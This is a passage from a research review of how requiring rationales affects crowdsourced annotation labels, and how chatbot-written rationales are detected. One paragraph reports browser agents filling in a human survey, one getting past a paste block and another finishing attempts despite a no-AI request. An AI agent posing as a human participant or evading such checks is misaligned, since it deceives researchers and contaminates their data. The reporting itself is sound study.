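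The randomized experiment suggested earlier could test the explanations directly by comparing three versions: a grade alone, a grade with an excerpt that workers are told nobody will read, and a grade with an excerpt that workers are told someone will check. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of looking for evidence, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of expecting a check. Having each worker grade one batch with excerpts and one without would show whether excerpts improve the same person's grades. No published annotation study appears to have done this, so the best evidence on the first two explanations comes from psychology.

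### Judgments that people expect to defend

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that accountability improved some judgments, made no difference to others and made some worse, depending largely on the timing and the audience.

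Requiring people to explain their judgments worked best when they learned of the requirement before forming an opinion. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, wanted to hear how people had reached the judgment and had not revealed its own view. People who knew what the audience thought tended to move toward that view. People who learned of the requirement only after making up their minds mostly defended the opinion they already had.

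An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read evidence from a criminal case, in different orders, and judged the defendant's guilt. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment did not give too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned this only after reading the evidence did, as did those who never expected to justify their judgment.

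A labelling task that requires a reason usually resembles the favourable condition, because workers know about the requirement before they read the item. Even if the instructions don't mention it and the text box appears only after the worker has chosen a label, workers know to expect it from the second item on.

Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that accountability helps mainly when mistakes come from inattention and people need no special training to correct them. This fits the earlier suggestion that requiring a reason helps more when annotators skim web pages than when they apply MicroTalk's unfamiliar rules.

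There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this research. Much of it comes from laboratory studies in which students expected to explain themselves to a researcher, whereas a crowd worker never meets the requester and mainly risks losing a few cents. Extra effort can also go to the wrong things. In some of the experiments, accountable people let irrelevant details influence their predictions more than other people did. And when a requester rejects any work that differs from the majority vote, workers know that the requester wants the majority answer, so they do best by guessing what the others will say.

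### The jam experiment

Looking for reasons can also make a judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, one group listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the other answered questions about something else. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had listed reasons and 0.55 for those who had not. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

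Wilson and Schooler argued that people who are asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then change their opinion to fit. If so, giving a sincere reason can still make the judgment worse.

The experiment shows only that giving reasons moved the students away from the experts' ranking, which is not a gold label. A student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam hasn't made a mistake. The students also had no definition of a good jam, whereas annotators usually have guidelines, and the relevance workers had a description of what the searcher wanted, which gave them something definite to look for.

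The risk is therefore greater when a label rests on an overall impression, such as how funny a joke is or which of two answers reads better, than when it depends on a fact in the text. Accuracy is hard to define for labels based on impressions, which may be why nobody seems to have looked for this harm in annotation.

### Plausible reasons that were not the cause

Even if the requirement improves labels, the reasons annotators give may not be the real ones. The classic argument comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that no shopper mentioned position, and that they cited supposed differences in quality instead.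 When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by qualities such as the knit, which seemed a more plausible reason than position.

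Critics have raised three objections:

- Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that researchers can detect such effects only by comparing many people. Each shopper made one choice and had no way to see the pattern.
- Newell and Shanks (2014) argued that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. If they examined the stockings from left to right and kept switching to the newest pair that seemed no worse, the last pair would usually win, but position would have influenced them only through those comparisons.
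- Ericsson and Simon (1980) accepted that people are bad at answering "why" questions after the event, but argued that they can report accurately what they are paying attention to while they do a task.

The third objection matters most for annotation. By Ericsson and Simon's argument, an annotator who highlights phrases while reading a review should give a more accurate account than one who writes a sentence after choosing a label. But neither is likely to mention an influence they never noticed, such as fatigue or the previous item.

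### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants were shown pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researcher then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice as if they had made it, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

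The experiment does not show that people's ordinary reasons are inventions. The participants were looking at a false record of their choice and may have trusted the photograph over their memory. They may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues that measured people's pupils and found signs that some had registered the swap without reporting it. The effect is weaker when people have views of their own. In a similar experiment on moral questions, participants noticed a third to a half of the reversals at the time.

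Wu repeated the trick with an annotation task. Fifty crowd workers each read 20 pairs of answers from an AI system and chose the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only the answer they had supposedly picked. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu then classified each justification by the answer it described.

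| What the participant wrote about | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself, such as "This is not the answer I selected" | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu stresses that 91% of the swaps went unreported. The second row shows that, among the 111 justifications that described one answer and did not mention a swap, 62% described the answer the participant had originally chosen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that these participants wrote from memory and barely looked at the new page, in which case their reasons may be a fair account of the original choice. Only about a fifth of all the justifications clearly defended the answer the participant had not chosen.

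Eleven participants objected to at least one swap during the task, and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu considers it unimportant to someone collecting labels whether a silent participant noticed the swap, since the wrong label ends up in the data either way. It does affect how to interpret the reasons, because a person who spots the mistake and writes a reason anyway is complying with the form rather than fooling themselves.

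The experiment has other weaknesses. Language models did most of the classification, and 13 justifications moved to another category in a second round of review. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, as participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. People are less likely to notice a swap when they barely cared about the choice. Annotation tools that keep both answers on the screen would make a swap easier to spot. Even so, the 42 justifications in the third row show that people can write a specific, sincere-sounding defence of a label they rejected a moment earlier.

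Defending a choice can also affect later ones. According to Wu, people who had received the wrong face in an earlier study were more likely to prefer it when they chose again. If annotators behave the same way, a reason invented for one label could influence how they label the next similar item.

### Explaining a label that somebody else chose

The choice blindness experiments trick people into defending a choice they did not make. Many annotation projects openly ask annotators to justify labels they did not choose. To build the e-SNLI dataset, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two sentences and the correct label for the pair, which was entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction, or neutral (neither). Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them.

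These explanations were designed to be written after the label was set, so the label could not have come from them. In most cases, nobody had judged the pair, because the earlier project that supplied the sentences had asked crowd workers to write the second sentence to fit a given label.

The explanations Camburu and colleagues collected are mostly good. They graded a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often justified only part of the sentence. A classifier that read only the explanation, and neither of the two sentences it was about, identified the label 96.8% of the time. This suggests that the explanations argue clearly for their labels, but it doesn't show how anyone would have judged the sentence pairs without being told the answer.

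The design also assumes that the explainers agree with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three kinds of task, including this one, in which researchers have found that assumption to be wrong. Jakobsen and colleagues avoided the problem by having people explain only labels they had chosen themselves, partly because earlier research had found that people make mistakes when explaining other people's choices.

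For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) built LiveNLI by asking 48 people to label pairs of sentences and explain their own labels. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of the 122 pairs, but all five had agreed on 12. The new annotators disagreed about those 12 as well, and gave legitimate explanations for the labels that differed from the original. Under the e-SNLI design, those who chose a different label would have had to argue for one they did not believe.

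### Evidence before the label

Annotators can gather evidence before they choose a label, rather than explain the label afterwards. Brandl and Eberle used this order for claims about climate change. Their annotators read five Wikipedia passages about each claim, marked the words that supported or refuted it, and then gave the claim an overall label. Most projects ask for the label first. Riedler and colleagues, for example, collected a label, then a short reason, then a confidence rating.

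No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human annotators to give the reason before or after the label. The closest evidence is Tetlock's 1983 result, but he varied when people learned they would have to justify their judgments, not when they justified them. The order on the screen may matter less than it seems, because an annotator who knows a reason will be required can think of it before choosing the label. Riedler and colleagues briefed their annotators in advance, so those annotators could have done this from the first item.

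Researchers have tested whether language models should give the label or the reason first, and the results favour the label. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3 predict which labels people would give to 259 pairs of sentences.

| What GPT-3 produced | Predictions that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.3% |
| Labels, then explanation | 24.7% |
| Explanation, then labels | 19.9% |

Accuracy also fell by about 2 points when Camburu and colleagues trained a small network to write the explanation before another chose the label, although more of its explanations were correct. Both results come from old systems and are weak evidence about people, but they show that putting the reason first does not necessarily improve the label.

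Asking for evidence before the judgment could go wrong with people too. Someone who has to paste a passage before grading a web page may settle on the first one that mentions the search terms, then choose a grade to match. In the jam experiment, giving reasons first moved people's judgments in the wrong direction.

### Different reasons for the same label

Annotators who choose the same label often justify it with different kinds of reasoning, which suggests that labels don't come from reasons in a simple way. *LiTEx* (2025) examined 1,002 items from e-SNLI, each with three explanations by different workers. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, pointing out that something is not mentioned, or relying on knowledge of social customs. On 613 items (61%), the explanations fell into more than one type.

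| Label | Items | More than one type of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 78% |
| Neutral | 327 | 48% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 57% |

One item has a sweatshirt in one sentence and a conflicting tank top in the other. Two workers highlighted exactly the same words, but one wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

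The 61% probably overstates how differently people think. The researchers treat "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" and "Tall and short are not the same" as different types of reasoning, though many readers would call them the same reason in different words. They also split long explanations with several arguments, so one worker could supply two types. This added 102 explanations, so it can account for at most 102 of the 613 items.

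Jiang and colleagues used a stricter test in LiveNLI, counting two explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. By that measure, people gave the same label for different reasons in 16 cases, about 13% of the items. In one, a speaker is sick of winter and the claim is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose "contradiction" because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

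Annotators also favour different kinds of reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* followed four LiveNLI annotators through the same 115 items, using the eight types of reasoning from *LiTEx*. One annotator relied on everyday knowledge in 54% of their explanations, and two others in 20% and 16%. The average overlap in their types of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 when all four chose the same label and 0.54 when they split across all three labels. In this small group, then, agreement on the label did not reliably show that annotators had reasoned alike. In one example from the paper, two annotators both pointed out that the text did not mention something, but one then chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

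These habits could mean that people reason differently or only that they write justifications differently, and the explanations can't settle which. LiveNLI does offer some evidence that explanations record more than an outsider could guess. Before the project began, linguists had worked out why annotators might disagree about most of these pairs. When one of the researchers sorted the annotators' explanations into nearly the same categories, the two sets of reasons matched poorly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30), though some of the mismatch may come from different people having done the two sortings. In 28 of the 122 items, the explanations revealed that annotators had been answering different questions. For example, when asked whether a commentator has "a very large pundit following due to his stance on air strikes", some had judged whether the following was large, and others whether his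 stance was the cause.

### A good argument or an accurate record

A rationale can be a good argument for a label without accurately describing how the annotator reached it, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Good argument for the label | Poor argument for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Probably an accurate record | A LiveNLI annotator chooses "contradiction" because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer | A MicroTalk worker gives the right answer about Bush's residence because "He was president", against the instructions |
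| Not a record of how anyone chose the label | An e-SNLI worker explains a label that came with the item | A participant in Wu's experiment praises the accuracy of an answer they had rejected, which calls Lucifer a planet |

Whether a rationale must accurately record how the annotator reached the judgment depends on its use. A classifier trained on highlighted phrases needs phrases that support the label, and Zaidan's highlights worked even though the annotator had known every label in advance. But to find out why annotators keep misreading an instruction, a researcher needs an accurate record, because a polished argument written afterwards could hide the mistake.

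Rationales that reflect badly on the annotator are often the most believable records of how the annotator reached a judgment. In LiveNLI, six explanations showed that their writers had misread the sentences, and all six labels differed from everyone else's. Someone inventing a respectable reason afterwards would be unlikely to reveal a misreading.

Requesters can also ask annotators what influenced their judgment instead of what would persuade a reader. For a set of common-sense questions, Jakobsen and colleagues told annotators to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. But people can get this kind of question wrong, as the shoppers did when they denied that position had affected their choice of stockings.

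## Empty, copied and machine-written rationales

Requesters also receive rationales that took no thought, such as stock sentences, restatements of the label and, increasingly, text from a chatbot. Annotators who misremember why they chose a label have at least thought about it.

### A sentence about rivers

CoS-E is a set of explanations that crowd workers wrote for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, examined the 1,221 explanations in its development set. The misspelled sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys." appears with 119 of the questions (9.7%) and seemed to fit only one of them. Sun and colleagues suspect that it was a default placeholder, but they don't say whether workers pasted it in or the project used it to fill gaps.

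Most of the other explanations were little better. One of the researchers sorted the whole set by whether each explanation added background knowledge and whether it gave the answer away.

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | 82 (6.7%), such as "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 547 (44.8%), such as "discount shop retail shop" |
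| Does not give it away | 59 (4.8%), such as "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 533 (43.7%), such as "This word is most relevant" |

Of the explanations, 88% added nothing to the question and its answer. The river sentence makes up about a fifth of the 533 in the bottom right.

The share of CoS-E explanations judged to give useful background depends on who judges them. The researcher's figure was 12% for the full development set. Mechanical Turk workers compared CoS-E with ECQA, a later set of explanations for the same questions, on a sample of 120 questions. They judged that 30% of the CoS-E explanations and 86% of the ECQA ones gave useful background. ECQA's workers had to explain why each option was right or wrong, which a single stock sentence can't do.

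### Explanations that only restate the answer

An explanation can give the answer away and still be good. ECQA's explanations did so about twice as often as CoS-E's (83% against 43%), because a good reason usually points to its conclusion. An explanation is empty when all it does is give the answer away.

To test for this, Sun and colleagues wrote their own empty explanations by turning each question and its answer into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." They then asked workers which version they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge.

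| Workers' choice, 100 questions from each set | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| The original explanation | 3% | 73% |
| The empty restatement | 5% | 9% |
| Neither | 92% | 14% |
| Either | 0% | 4% |

Computer measures of explanation quality can miss the problem. Two earlier ones measured how much more accurately a model predicts the label after reading the explanation, and a restatement does well on that test because it contains the label. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each explanation with a restatement instead:

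score = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the label, r is the explanation and b is the restatement. Researchers train one model, g′, to predict the label from the restatement alone, and another, g, to predict it from the restatement and the explanation together. For example, if g′ gives the label a probability of 0.6 and g gives it 0.9, the score is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different label scores below zero.

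On ECQA, the two older measures gave bare restatements high scores and REV gave them low ones, as its design guarantees. REV needs models trained on a large set of good explanations, so it is better suited to judging a finished dataset than to checking workers' answers as they arrive. It can also give a high score to a good argument for a wrong label.

### Length limits, matching, review and rejection

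The simplest defence is a minimum length. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 questions about film stills. Crowd workers wrote the questions, correct answers and rationales, and the software required at least five words for each rationale. This rule would have rejected the four-word river sentence but accepted "This word is most relevant" and the ten-word stock sentence in Nangia's sample.

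The software also checked that workers referred to specific people or objects in the picture at least once, on average, per set of question, answer and rationale. These references tie the text to the item, as an excerpt does, but a worker could put all of them in the question and still write a generic rationale.

Matching excerpts against the document does not catch irrelevant passages, and a strict match also rejects some honest work, such as a sentence the worker retyped and corrected, or an "N/A". For free text, a program can compare the justifications with each other. Counting identical sentences would have exposed the river sentence at once, but workers can evade the count by changing a few words.

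Human review catches more but is more expensive. For *From Recognition to Cognition*, the first author marked a written sample from each applicant and then reviewed work every 48 hours. When this took too long, the team paid its best workers 40 cents per task to give detailed feedback on other workers' tasks, covering about one task in fifty. Each task contained one to three questions and paid 22 cents for each question with its answer and rationale, so detailed feedback on every task would have added between 60% and 180% to the cost.

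Reviewers who read only a few of each worker's rationales often miss occasional nonsense. If a worker writes nonsense in ten of 100 tasks, a reviewer who reads two of the 100 has only about a 19% chance of seeing any. Almost every rationale in the finished dataset is unique, so the project did keep out stock sentences. But the team used the exam, software checks, reviews and fairly good pay together, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

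Requesters can also refuse to pay for bad work. Sun and colleagues warned workers in one of their own rating tasks that they would check answers by hand and might reject bad ones and block the worker. This threat is credible when the text is plainly empty, but much weaker when the text reads well and the requester only suspects that the worker didn't write it.

### How many workers use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries by people and by language models, combined it with records of workers' keystrokes, and estimated that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), compared the team's classifier with GPTZero,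 a commercial detector. Their overall estimates were close, at 33.3% and 28.5%, but their results differed more on the summaries that looked machine-written, which a requester might refuse to pay for, than on the rest.

Newer measurements vary widely between marketplaces. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic researchers. The survey paid $15 an hour and accepted only people with approval rates above 98%.

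| Version of the survey | Marketplace | People | Suspected of using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The Prolific figures represent four people, one person and nobody, which is too few to show whether the request helped. The gap between the marketplaces is far too large to be chance, but 41% of the people in the first Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised operators may account for many of the responses.

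Most experiments on rationales recruited workers from Mechanical Turk before those workers could have a chatbot write their rationales. A requester who repeated McDonnell's open design there today could get very different workers and might not see the same accuracy gains.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. That figure doesn't show what share of the answers came from a chatbot, and people worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part. These studies all measured summaries, survey answers or researchers' impressions, and none measured how often annotators use a chatbot to justify a label.

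Free-text justifications are more vulnerable to machine writing than excerpts because a chatbot saves more work on them. A worker can get a two-sentence justification by pasting the question into a chatbot, but copying an excerpt straight from the page is easier than copying the page into a chatbot and copying a passage back. A program can also detect excerpts that a chatbot has misquoted, and a tool that asks for highlights has no text box to paste into. But these obstacles protect only the excerpt, because the worker can still ask the chatbot whether the page is relevant.

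Simple checks on free text also fail to catch chatbot answers. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot answers to one question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, so a minimum length would have penalised honest people. Chatbot answers were more similar in meaning than people's, but their wording varies, so a search for identical sentences would miss them.

### What logs and detectors can show

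A web page can record when a worker types, pastes or switches to another tab. Xu and Malkin suspected people of using a chatbot if they copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or if they pasted into every open question. They also counted people who admitted using one.

The log shows that text came from somewhere else, but rarely shows the source. It can cast suspicion on someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Occasionally the evidence is direct. One participant pasted text that included the words "Ask ChatGPT", which the chatbot's website shows beside selected text, and deleted them before submitting. But the researchers never knew for certain who had used a chatbot, so they could not calculate how often their rules were wrong.

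Two people who read the answers without seeing the logs agreed fairly well about which ones looked machine-written (alpha = 0.72). There was also evidence from the logs and admissions against 80% of the participants these readers suspected, and against 11 participants they did not suspect.

Fast completion is a poor clue to chatbot use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers listed unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Self-reports are inconclusive too. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using a chatbot, while 34% of those in a 2025 study that Velutharambath and colleagues cite said they did. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution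 of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that classifiers, behavioural clues and self-reports gave different estimates of chatbot use for the same group of Prolific participants.

Even a fairly good detector flags many honest workers when few workers cheat. Suppose 80 of 1,000 workers use a chatbot, and a detector flags 80% of chatbot text and 10% of human text. It flags 64 of the 80 chatbot users and 92 of the 920 honest workers, so most of the people it flags wrote their own answers. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, while 13 had done nothing about the workers. Six had kept the suspected answers in their data without marking them.

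With paste blocked, 29% of participants on Mechanical Turk still gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Another 14% of responses had no keystroke record, which suggests that people had switched off or altered the page's code.

Browser agents, which use a language model to operate a web page, leave different traces. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck when the page blocked pasting. Claude's agent entered text without producing paste or typing events, so the block did not stop it, but the missing events are a clue that an agent was used. Gemini's agent refused to fill in the survey in every attempt, including all 30 at the ordinary version. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Claude's agent also refused every time, but Perplexity's finished 7 of 30 attempts. The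 agents change quickly, and Xu and Malkin did not tell them to lie about being AI, so other tests may give different results.

### The label beside a pasted reason

A pasted reason can accompany a perfectly good label, a chatbot's label or a random click.

| What the worker did | Where the label came from | What the reason records |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the item, then asked a chatbot to write up the reason | The worker | Perhaps the worker's idea, in other words |
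| Asked a chatbot for both | The chatbot | An argument by the chatbot |
| Clicked an answer at random, then asked a chatbot to defend it | Chance | An argument for a label that nobody had considered |

A requester may not be able to tell from the text alone which of these happened. If the chatbot chose the label, the label may well be right. But five workers who ask the same chatbot are not giving five independent opinions, so the requester can't learn much from their agreement or from a majority vote.

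In a survey by Xu and Malkin, only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Three chatbots answered the question correctly when the researchers tried it. The researchers suggest that the suspected users had a chatbot write their written answers and clicked through the rest of the survey without paying attention.

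The comparison confounds chatbot use with platform, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others came from Prolific. Careless clicking may be more common on Mechanical Turk whether or not people use chatbots. Either way, when a requester deletes a suspicious rationale but keeps its label, the label may be worse than the rationale.

### When the annotation tool supplies the reason

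Some annotation tools could offer a machine-written reason for the annotator to accept or edit. This saves typing, but it removes both ways a required reason might improve a label. The annotator no longer has to look for evidence, and has less cause to worry about defending text that came from the tool. The machine-written reason may also influence the label. In *Closing the Loop*, annotators who read ChatGPT's explanations labelled more posts as sponsored.

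Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured this influence more carefully. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, half from SIQA, on social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA, on general common sense. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against both the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. People recruited on Prolific then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which produced 3,000 ratings. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study.

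| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General common sense, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General common sense, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their plausibility ratings by almost half a point. Arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by more than a point, and even arguments for correct answers lowered them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious, and take the argument to mean that the answer is merely plausible.

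The earlier study's raters may have been more generous, which could also explain that drop. Comparing the argument for an answer with the argument against it avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings come from the new study. On questions where people hardly need help, the average rating differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale depending on whether the argument was for or against the answer.

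On average, the correct answers always scored higher than the wrong ones, so a single argument would not usually have changed which answer people thought better. But the gap shrank in every condition. For social situations it fell from 1.77 points without arguments to about 1 point with any of them, and showing both sides did not restore it. A tool that shows its reason only after the annotator has chosen a label avoids this influence, unless the annotator can go back and change the label. The reason is then a post-hoc rationale, though, and one the annotator didn't write.

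## Using rationales to check labels

An excerpt chosen in good faith can show that the label beside it is wrong. In the pilot study by Kutlu and colleagues, one worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then supported the rating with a passage that began "The dogs listed here all require a new home." The worker had probably clicked the wrong button. With the excerpt, a requester can find the mistake without opening the page.

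### Comparing excerpts by program

Requesters rarely have time to read every excerpt, so Kutlu and colleagues tried to automate part of the check. They expected accurate workers to quote similar passages from a page. Before taking the majority vote, they therefore discarded the labels of workers whose excerpts resembled nobody else's.

Both of their methods start by measuring how similar two excerpts are. One measure they used is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that appear in both excerpts by the number that appear in either. The first method, Top-N, keeps a fixed number of workers per page:

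1. Measure the similarity of every pair of excerpts. Five workers make ten pairs.
2. Sort the pairs from most to least similar.
3. Go down the list and keep the workers in each pair until there are N of them.
4. Take a majority vote of their labels.

The second method, Threshold, lets the number vary:

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of excerpts.
2. Take the highest similarity and round it down to the nearest 0.1. This is the cut-off for the page.
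3. Keep every worker whose excerpt reaches the cut-off with at least one other worker's.
4. Take a majority vote of their labels.

Here is an invented example in which three workers quote from the website of an animal shelter.

| Worker | Excerpt | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Our shelter has dogs for adoption" | 6 |
| 2 | "Our shelter has dogs and cats for adoption" | 8 |
| 3 | "Sign up for our newsletter" | 5 |

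| Pair | Words in both | Words in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |

The highest similarity is 0.75, so the Threshold cut-off is 0.7. Workers 1 and 2 reach it, but worker 3 does not. Top-N with N = 2 keeps the same two workers. Suppose that workers 1 and 2 rated the page relevant, while worker 3 and two others, who also pasted unrelated text, rated it not relevant. An unfiltered vote would give the wrong answer, three to two. Threshold filtering would leave only the two correct votes.

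On the 700 pages of the original experiment, Threshold raised the accuracy of a vote of five from 92% to 96% with two grades and from 84% to 91% with three, a net gain of 28 and 49 pages. This cost nothing extra because the team had already paid for the excerpts. Top-N with N set to 3 reached 93% and 91%, respectively. The team had chosen N and the rounding rule in the pilot, so they did not fit either to these pages.

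Both methods have a weakness in that they reward workers for quoting the same text, whether or not their judgments are right. If two workers copy the first line of a page without reading further, their similarity is 1, the Threshold cut-off is also 1, and everyone who found a better passage is excluded. The same happens if two workers type the fixed sentence meant for pages whose text did not help them. Irrelevant pages are a particular problem because honest workers have no obvious passage to agree on.

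### A follow-up in which filtering failed

In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) used the excerpt task on a much larger scale. They collected 24,955 judgments, five for each of 4,991 pages, for the 50 topics of TREC's 2014 Web Track. Threshold filtering made these labels worse.

| How the team combined the labels | Without filtering | With Threshold filtering |
|---|---|---|
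| Majority vote | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 79.8% | 74.9% |

The loss is about 100 pages for the majority vote and 245 for the other method. Even without filtering, the labels were much less accurate than in the first experiment, where accuracy was 92%.

The researchers did not identify the cause of the reversal. In the 2020 article, they suggest only that several differences in study design might explain it. The 2018 workers read saved copies of pages, often with missing images, while the earlier workers had read live pages. The researchers also list a pay cut from 10 cents to 5, but this can't explain the reversal, since only the pilot had paid 10 cents.

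The order of the pages is a more likely explanation. In the first experiment, workers received pages from different topics at random. In 2018, they stayed on one topic until they had finished its pages, which helped them judge consistently. In a test on 370 pages, a vote of five workers was right 78.1% of the time when workers stayed on one topic and 67.3% when the topics were mixed.

But staying on one topic also concentrated the careless work. A program found that 2,878 judgments (11.5%) quoted text that was not on the page, and these clustered in a few topics. On a topic about the worst tornadoes in the United States, 46% of judgments were spam, meaning the workers had plainly ignored the instructions. If those judgments fell on the topic's pages at random, about three quarters of the pages had at least two spam judgments. Wherever two careless workers pasted the same text, Threshold would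 have kept them and discarded the honest workers.

This explanation is a guess, because the team did not report how often the pasted texts matched. They could test it by removing excerpts that are not on the page and running the filter again. A requester should remove those excerpts first in any case, since doing so requires no assumption about what good workers quote.

The 2018 study had no version without excerpts, so it can't confirm that requiring them improves labels. *Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing this by comparing the same judgments with an older crowd collection. A majority vote matched the official labels on 80% of the newer pages and 65% of the older ones. But the topics, pages and workers all differed, and the older pages came from the 2009 track, whose official labels the team had distrusted in their pilot.

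### A second worker who sees the first one's reason

A requester can show excerpts to another person instead of comparing them by program. In the two-stage task described in the 2020 article by Kutlu and colleagues, one worker rated a page and quoted a passage. Four other workers then saw the page, the rating and the passage, which the instructions attributed to someone called Tom. They confirmed or changed the rating and explained why in their own words.

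In one example from the pilot, Tom rated a dog rescue site "definitely relevant" and quoted its invitation to view the dogs. The reviewer lowered the rating to "probably relevant" because the site was Australian and Alice was probably looking for an organisation in the United States. One of the researchers, rating the page blind, had also chosen "probably relevant".

The first worker was wrong on 22% of the 700 pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of these errors, or 18% of all pages. The reported rate of new errors was 0%, but the figures are rounded to whole percentages, so reviewers could have introduced errors on up to three pages.

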